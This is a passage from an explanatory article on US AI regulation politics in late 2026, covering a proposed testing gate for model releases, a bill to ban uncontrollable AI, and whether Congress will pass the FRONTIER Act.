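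Other critics think a gate would be too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a ban because he thinks authoritarian governments would then build such systems first. The disagreement depends partly on whether anyone can make very capable models safe. If nobody can, a gate that usually lets models through after a delay would only postpone the harm.

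### Will Congress act?

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Republicans, who control Congress until January, have taken little action and that Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Obernolte still hopes to pass a bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The bill would put the testing centre into law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). That would be about ten times the budget the Associated Press reports.

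The Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They could pass a law, but overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If everyone voted, they would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. On 1 December three speakers on a panel about AI law, one from a state legislature, one from industry and one from a privacy group, doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year.

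Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, perhaps without Obernolte. The new version would add audits of the use of AI to build more capable AI. The original would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits, but an outline she published on 19 November would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one. If Congress passes nothing, states can still impose their own duties on developers, and the federal government will keep deciding case by case whether to ask a company to delay a release.
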